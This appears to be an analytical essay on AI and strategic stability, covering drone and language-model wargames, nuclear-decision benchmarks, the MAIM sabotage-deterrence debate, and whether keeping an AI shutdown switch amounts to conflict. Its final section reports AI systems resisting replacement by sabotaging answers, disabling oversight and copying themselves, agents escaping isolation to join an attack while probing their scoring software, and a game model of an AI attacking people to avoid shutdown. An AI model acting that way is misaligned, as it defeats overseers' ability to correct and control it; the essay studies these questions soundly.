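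Restraint after each loss also doesn't guarantee fewer conflicts, because governments send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft leads to retaliation 40% of the time and shooting down a drone only 10% of the time. If the switch to drones makes shootdowns five times as common, there would be an average of 0.5 retaliations for every 0.4 before the switch. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so even if Lin-Greenberg is right about how leaders respond, drones could increase the total danger.

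His aircraft were also under remote control. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined autonomy more directly in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their exploratory study of conventional conflict included a wargame in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. Players changed these settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is a form of Schelling's discarded steering wheel, except that a commander can regain control by changing the setting again.

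In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems caused escalation that the players had not intended. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. RAND also warned that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially attempts to de-escalate. It concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing them with machines might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally's security. These two conclusions are in some tension, since an ally would normally worry about relying on a force that deters less.

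The two sets of games can be reconciled by looking at how much time people had to deliberate. Lin-Greenberg's officers had time to discuss the loss of a drone and decided that it meant little. In RAND's game, fast-moving systems could worsen the situation before anyone had such a discussion. People have a reason for restraint when no pilot was aboard, but they can act on it only if they still control the decision to retaliate. In the imaginary clash over Estonia, ramming a stray drone is probably a minor incident, and the serious escalation comes when the battery automatically fires back.

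### What language models did in simulated crises

Wargames with officers are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

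On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it would do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to full nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear levels had a 5–15% chance of becoming more escalatory by accident, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental.

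Payne reports that 95% of the games included the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Opponents de-escalated after only 4 of 28 moves (14%) at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Elsewhere, the study reports 18% for the same threshold and 25% for a larger set of 268 nuclear moves that includes threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

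Payne presents the 14% figure as a failure of deterrence. By Schelling's definitions it is closer to a failure of compellence, because the moves came during a fight and the study measured whether the rival then backed down. A test of deterrence would have to count the attacks that a model decided against because of the likely response.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models, which escalated because they predicted it would not respond. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and reached the nuclear-strike level in all of them. It twice reached full nuclear war, but both times an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

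The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so making concessions was a bad strategy. The instructions also encouraged force. In one scenario, each model was told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' storylines, because only certain scenarios had deadlines. Those storylines included a threat to overthrow the model's government and an imminent nuclear attack, which might make a human player more aggressive too.

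The accidents may be the most realistic part of the games' design. They happened in 86% of the games, and some models tried to exploit the impression of recklessness an accident had created. A real government would also struggle to prove that its software had made an error, which is one reason Horowitz favours an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

### A larger test, with arms control

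*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put simpler questions to more models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were split equally between arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another country that is building them. In one escalation scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers changed the countries and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

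Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common:

| Model | Threatened or used nuclear weapons | Gave the same answer all five times on escalation | Declined to cooperate on arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 48% |
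| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 37% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 72% |

Restraint in a crisis did not predict willingness to cooperate on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the others. A typical arms control question asked whether Russia should join a nuclear test ban that might help its rivals in the long run, and the model could only answer yes or no. The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates the refusals. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the arms control questions with "None of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real negotiators usually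 want conditions too, above all a way to check that the other side is complying.

The answers also varied between runs. On escalation, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

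Some of the large gap between these results and Payne's arises because the benchmark counts nuclear use per decision, while Payne counts it per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, which is higher than any model's actual rate in the benchmark, about 47% of games would include it. That is about half of Payne's 95%. The remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the stories and the effect of playing against an opponent who is also escalating. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the source of such escalation.

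OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the figures for particular models are out of date. The more lasting finding is that a model's advice can change with the deadline or the country, and from one run to the next, which matters to any staff officer who uses such a model to draft options. However, the games are weak evidence about how states behave, because the models do not answer to voters or generals and a nuclear war would not harm them. They are even weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the software that guides an interceptor drone does not reason about credibility or national decline. Its most likely errors are more basic, such as mistaking a stray aircraft for an attack.

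### Does a secure deterrent make governments careful?

Horowitz tries to settle the argument about nuclear forces by asking when a government would want to take risks with AI. Pessimists assume that armed forces will automate dangerous decisions to gain speed. Horowitz replies that armed forces also want weapons that work and can be controlled, and that leaders dislike giving up choices about nuclear war. The US Air Force, for example, decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop".

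Horowitz thinks the value of automating nuclear warning or launch systems depends on a government's second-strike capability. A government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains little from automation and takes on a new risk of accidents. One that fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack has more reason to rely on a fast but unreliable machine. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats may be especially tempted, because a machine will carry out orders that a soldier might refuse. That obedience would also make it a poor substitute for an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who judged a Soviet missile warning in 1983 to be a false alarm.

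Russia is an awkward case for this otherwise sensible account of motives. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" and suggests that its conventional weakness makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. If so, a large arsenal is not enough to make a government careful.

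Horowitz and the pessimists also disagree less than they seem to. He accepts that governments would take more risks if AI made their submarines and mobile missiles easy to find. They disagree mainly about whether such tracking will work and how far to trust armed forces to notice when their own systems are not ready.

His argument is mainly about nuclear systems, and a secure deterrent could have the opposite effect on conventional ones. Strategists have long described a stability-instability paradox, in which rivals who feel safe from nuclear war take more risks in smaller fights because they expect those fights to stay small. A government that would never automate its nuclear missiles might therefore let armed drones operate freely over the Baltic or the Taiwan Strait. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that its rival could lose many drones there without wanting a war. The results are less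 reassuring if one of the drones automatically fires back at a crewed ship.

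## Can threats to sabotage AI projects stop a race to superintelligence?

A government that trusts its nuclear weapons to survive an attack can be patient, but it might lose that trust if a rival were about to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that the government would then sabotage the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They think governments could turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

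### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state whose rival is racing ahead in AI. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding the submarines and missile launchers that now guarantee nuclear retaliation. Because either outcome threatens the state's survival, they conclude that it would act before knowing which one to expect.

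*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

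Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the episode is at least as good a precedent for restraint as for sabotage.

Under MAIM, a state would respond to a threatening project in stages, starting with spying and moving on to covert sabotage. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physically strike data centres or power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the world, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt and hard to protect. A data centre deep underground, for example, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

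Governments would still need to keep the sabotage from growing into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to tell each other which responses to expect, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Rivals would also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

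Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Agreed rules could make governments safer if they are going to sabotage each other anyway, but a doctrine of sabotage would create a new danger if they would not otherwise do so.

### Why growing power can cause a war

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one.

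Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed territory. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1 a period. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would.

Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about their strength. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its at 0.6, A will insist on a share of 0.65 and B on 0.5, which add up to more than 1. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such disagreements likely, because assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

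The fear behind MAIM can cause a war even when both sides judge their strength correctly. If both know AI will raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 from the next period onwards, war will then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A will be able to take everything. A could promise to keep giving B a fair share, but B knows that A would later gain by breaking that promise. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

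The most that A can credibly offer is the whole prize today, which is worth 1. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.3 in every period. Let *d* be B's discount factor, the value it places today on receiving 1 in the next period. Attacking is then worth

0.3 + 0.3*d* + 0.3*d*² + … = 0.3 / (1 − *d*)

This is more than 1 whenever *d* is above 0.7. If *d* is 0.9, attacking is worth 3, and nothing A can offer today would prevent it. Both sides would regret the war, because it destroys 2 of the 10 they could have divided.

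A believable limit on A's growth removes B's motive to fight. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.6, B could count on at least 0.3 a period without fighting. The limit could also allow some growth. If it held A's chance at 0.65, war would still be worth 0.25 a period to B later on, so A could not safely offer it less. With *d* at 0.9, those later payments are worth 2.25 today, and A could add 0.75 in the first period to match the 3 that B could expect from fighting now. A would prefer this to war because it would keep 7 of the total instead of an expected 5.

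The speed of the change matters too. If A's chance rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in ten steps of 0.03, A could offer B enough in each period that war would never be B's better choice, though B would still end up with nothing.

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, thinks in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge gradually, through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will let one country dominate the rest. Fearon argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear deterrents could survive superintelligence, which would also make a single decisive moment less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden jump, and their proposal makes much more sense if they are right.

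### Can a rival tell when to act?

To use MAIM, a government must know how close its rival is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres, which spies can watch most easily, may be poor guides to this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it surprised them. A government might also overestimate its rival's progress and, for instance, attack it for stockpiling chips that it only wanted for offering cloud computing.

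Arnold also fears a version of the Hobbesian trap, in which a government with a harmless project strikes first because it expects sabotage. Spying could make this worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research as well.

Even with perfect information, governments would still have to decide how much progress is too much. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to salami tactics, since AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. David Abecassis makes the same comparison in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives his own views. A company can get closer to a recursion without aiming for one, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have started this process.

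The relevant threshold may also depend on the other side's progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the danger to China comes from the gap between its AI and America's. If Chinese systems always remained nearly as good, China could probably live with American superintelligence. A red line based on this gap would match the danger better than one based on a particular capability, but each government would have to measure two secret programmes.

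Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a useful red line, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

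These comparisons are only partly convincing. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious, whereas a recursion could begin without any visible change to the data centre. When a law uses the word "reasonable", a court can hear both sides before anyone is punished, but a government under MAIM would be judging its own case, possibly within weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a good reply if governments would attack even without MAIM, but there are reasons to doubt that they would. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, if sabotage is the natural response to AI progress, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond controls on chip exports. Mazarr thinks that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently sees decisive defeat approaching. If so, a declared readiness to sabotage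 could make leaders respond to a false alarm they would otherwise have ignored.

Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular, because a state is supposed to make its rival accept inspectors by threatening sabotage, yet needs the inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. He recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see, and stopping AI development there would leave a wider margin for error. It would also delay many of AI's benefits, so governments might find it harder to accept than a ban on recursion alone.

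### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage is reliable enough. Developers watch their training closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development. Such exercises are weak evidence because their designers choose how well sabotage works.

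The threat of sabotage deters a project only if the sabotage is very likely to work. If a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, it is worth starting unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of stopping it. A cautious government might give up even if the chance were lower, and Abecassis accepts that this helps MAIM. But if leaders believe that the winner will rule the world, they will value success at far more than ten times the cost, which raises the chance needed to deter them.

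In a 2025 commentary, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, similarly objected that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think fewer attacks would be enough because AI projects depend on a few huge data centres and a fragile supply chain for chips. The number of targets depends on the goal, because interrupting one project is much easier than destroying a country's ability to start another.

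In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence through threats of sabotage to become harder over time. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the most capable humans at every mental task. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need less computing power to reach a given level of capability and may be able to spread the work across many sites. Deterrence could slow this progress for a while but probably could not stop it permanently.

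Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival decides to race. The rival would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. It might also choose less dangerous methods, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

A delay would also matter if it was longer than the rival's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025. With a lead that short, a year's delay to the American project would put China ahead, unless the United States sabotaged China's project too. If each side delayed the other by a year, the gap would stay the same, but researchers would have another year to work on safety. MAIM may therefore be more useful for slowing a race than for preventing one, but only if the sabotage does not start a war.

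### Would sabotage start a war?

A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders took that threat seriously, they might accept the risk that the United States would build superintelligence. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and hiding its AI projects, although Wildeford and Delaney call this risky.

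Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They add that leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible are less likely to start a preventive war over it. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders might take that risk again if they could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

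The danger could grow as computer security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that large AI projects may use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in the projects' security. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could enforce MAIM only with missiles. It might fire them at the wrong data centre, especially if its rival had begun to hide its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect more people to accept this as the danger becomes clearer. But the law would also have to change, and a government under attack would probably respond before either opinion or the law had changed. They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons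 to retaliate with.

### How far does the comparison with nuclear deterrence go?

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, a visible attack, certainty about who is responsible and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are the ability to retaliate, the success of the retaliation and continued control over the weapons.

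Hendrycks and Khoja reject much of this comparison because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state that sees a project as a threat sabotages it without waiting for an attack. MAIM also does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a developer may hold back for fear of sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible.

This reply answers several items on the list, but it abandons the main reason for thinking nuclear deterrence is stable. Mazarr argues that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

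*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear side of this argument in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize *V* is at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile if the prize is worth at least about 12, but at a 10% chance the prize must be worth at least 910. Waiting therefore makes more sense than striking when the enemy has a secure second-strike capability.

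Under the same model's assumptions, a country that builds and controls AGI will dominate its rival completely, so the loser has no second strike. If that is right, a state has to act before the race ends, and waiting becomes more dangerous as its rival gets closer. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM needs to hold for only some years, until governments have built a more reliable inspection system. That is a more modest aim than MAD's, though those years would include the period when each side had most reason to fear a sudden breakthrough.

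### What does a state gain by complying?

MAIM needs an assurance as well as a threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, objected that a state that halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A state facing that threat might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

MAIM does not require states to give up all AI. A state that does not attempt an intelligence recursion can keep its ordinary AI industry, which gives it something to lose. The threat's effectiveness therefore depends on how confident the state is that its rival will spare that industry if the state holds back.

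In an example with invented numbers, a country's ordinary AI industry is worth 40, and superintelligence would be worth another 100. If the country attempts a recursion, it has a 20% chance of succeeding, and otherwise its rival destroys the whole industry. Defying the threat is therefore worth 0.2 × 140 = 28. Complying is worth 40 times the chance that the rival keeps its promise to spare ordinary data centres, which comes to 28 if that chance is 70%. Defiance is the better choice if the country sees more than a 30% chance that the rival will destroy those data centres anyway.

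A state would have several reasons to doubt that rivals would spare its AI projects if they were harmless. A rival that wants to win in business or war gains from weakening even a harmless AI industry. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre is harmless also learn where it is and how it works, which would help anyone who later wanted to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build up their ability to carry out cyberattacks so that they can avoid using missiles. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable and the promise of restraint less so, which is the assurance dilemma that Pauly described.

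Secrecy further weakens the promise not to sabotage a country that complies. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that a threat can work when nobody can identify the saboteur, but an assurance cannot work then. Training often goes wrong without sabotage, so a country that complied and then suffered a failure might not know whether its rival had broken its word. It could not easily prove a violation to others either, and its rival would face few consequences for cheating.

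Abecassis suggests combining threats with believable promises to share the benefits of AI. In Fearon's model, the promises would help only if the side that pulled ahead still had to share. A joint project, or a supply of chips that neither country could cut off alone, might do more to ensure this than a written promise.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, rather than threatening to do so. The United States would also keep up in AI development, gather better intelligence about foreign programmes and prepare society for AI-related attacks and accidents. He calls this arrangement Resilient Equilibrium. He accepts that there is too little trust for the promises alone to be enough, and sees them as a basis for further measures.

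Such a pledge does not remove the motive in Fearon's example. The state that is falling behind would be promising to stay peaceful while its rival became strong enough to take everything, and it would have good reason to break its word. The pledge is more believable if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects. His plan also includes hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI facilities so that a surprise attack could not destroy them, but under MAIM these steps would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. To reassure its rival, a government would have to protect its data centres while leaving enough of them open to inspection.

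Other RAND analysts also focus on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Their plan could help the United States survive a dangerous period, but it would do less to prevent somebody from losing control of a powerful AI.

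### Could the rivals cooperate instead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against every country's interests, including the likely winner's. They use a series of payoff tables to show how the argument changes a country's incentives. These are the payoffs for one country:

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
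| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is dangerous, and the winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last row, the game becomes a stag hunt, and holding back is better if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses game theory to ask when a pause would serve states' own interests, reports that other researchers also describe the race as a problem of trust.

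The middle row shows that restraint is attractive only if cooperation offers something beyond avoiding the dangers of a race. With those payoffs, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country would therefore have no reason to hold back unless it was certain that its rival would too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but this result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

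They suggest that rivals could study AI safety together, prevent dangerous misuse and agree on tests for advanced systems. If the risks seemed too great, countries could agree not to build AGI at all. Any serious agreement would need verification, and enforcement that keeps countries from gaining by cheating. They think such cooperation would be less likely than deterrence to start a war, and they point out that Cold War rivals cooperated in important ways.

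Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful about voluntary restraint. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, saying that enforcement would have to be very strong. They mention severe economic sanctions but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions might also be too slow, because a country that expected to complete a recursion within months could put up with them until it had won.

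Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, and that countries would use that time better if they cooperated. But they are unsure whether it would reduce the danger overall, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. They also worry that countries might train their AI systems to outwit and overpower foreign rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power and harder for their own makers to control.

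## Is readiness to shut down an AI system a conflict with that system?

A country that trained its AI systems to outwit foreign rivals would want a reliable way to switch those systems off. Keeping such a switch need not be hostile to the system. The simplest stop mechanism in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press if a passenger falls. Because the escalator has no goals and cannot react to the button, the button is a safety device rather than a threat.

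"Conflict" is a reasonable word when an AI system has goals that shutdown would frustrate and can foresee shutdown and act to prevent it. A chess program has a goal of sorts, and unplugging it would stop it from winning. But it evaluates only moves on the board and cannot prevent being unplugged, so its owner is not in conflict with it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Salib and Goldstein report that the models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight and even tried to copy themselves to other servers. These tactics served objectives the models had in the test, so they are better evidence of an ability to resist than of a settled wish to survive.

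In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This behaviour was certainly strategic, but Perez cites an independent investigation that found the agents were mainly trying to understand the software that scored them, which is a different motive from avoiding shutdown.

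A shutdown can also cause a dispute in which the AI system takes no part. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The dispute was between Anthropic and the government, which disagreed about the evidence of danger and the proper legal process.

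### Could readiness lead to a war?

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. This definition is much narrower than Hobbes's, and under it neither having an off switch without using it nor pressing it once counts as war. Goldstein is concerned that people and AI systems with human-level power and conflicting goals might fail to settle their differences peacefully. He applies the bargaining model of war to them and finds three likely causes of failure.

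Poor information about who would win could lead to war between humans and an AI system. Multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of how a system would fare in a fight, and there has never been such a war to learn from. People may also be too confident because they think of AI as a tool that could never bargain or rebel. Readiness to shut a system down can make these misjudgments worse, because engineers have good reason to hide shutdown methods that the system might otherwise defeat, and a system that doesn't know about those methods may overrate its chances.

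Shifts in power can also cause conflict. AI systems tend to improve, sometimes suddenly, so people may want to act before a system becomes too strong to control. An off switch shifts power the other way, because a system that accepts one becomes weaker. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to it, so people must offer it at least that much to avoid a fight. If it accepts a switch that cuts its chance to 5%, fighting is worth only 0.04, and people can take back most of what they offered. A system that foresees this has a reason to refuse the switch, even if both sides would prefer a deal to a fight.

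Goldstein's remaining cause, a lack of focal points, affects how far a war would spread. Human enemies often limit their wars at obvious lines, such as a coast, the use of nuclear weapons or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that shows restraint alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. Restraint is then worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show it too, and it is hard to be that confident without familiar lines.

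He suggests better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and a clear separation between civilian and military AI. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war could stop at a border. But a territory would also give them a base where humans could not switch them off, which is the kind of power shift he fears.

### Why both sides might attack

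Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a game in which people and an AI system can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the system is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Both kinds of attack are meant to be permanent, because an opponent that was only weakened might retaliate.

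| | People attack | People ignore the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI system ignores people** | AI system 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone cannot solve it.

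The payoffs come from a scenario in which a company owns an AI system, which the law treats as property. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the system resists, police and perhaps soldiers will side with the company. The system then has a reason to disable everyone who might help shut it down, even though most of them gain nothing from replacing it.

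Threatening the system with further punishment would not help because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, it already expects the worst that people can do to it. This is an extreme case of Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance that the punishment will be withheld if the target complies.

The prediction depends heavily on the payoffs. If the AI system needed people to run its power stations, and people needed the system just as much, attacking an opponent that held back might yield a payoff of only 2,500. Each side would then prefer peace if it expected the other to remain peaceful, which makes the game a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein accept that such games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model is better read as a test of remedies than as a forecast.

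### Can trade give an AI system an assurance?

An obvious remedy is a legal right not to be shut down. In a second version of the game, people exploit the system but face a penalty if they violate its rights. If the system obeys, it gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. Attacking would get the system only 1,000, so it now does better by obeying, and the result is an unequal peace.

This peace is fragile because it depends on how much there is to divide. People must give the system more than 1,000 to make it obey, and keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. They can do both if exploiting a system without rights would bring them 5,000, but no division would work if it brought them only 3,999. The promise is also hard to believe, because every gain for the system is a loss for people, who could repeal the right once they were losing too much.

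Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court in which to sue. They propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce each small deal, and both sides would gain from it.

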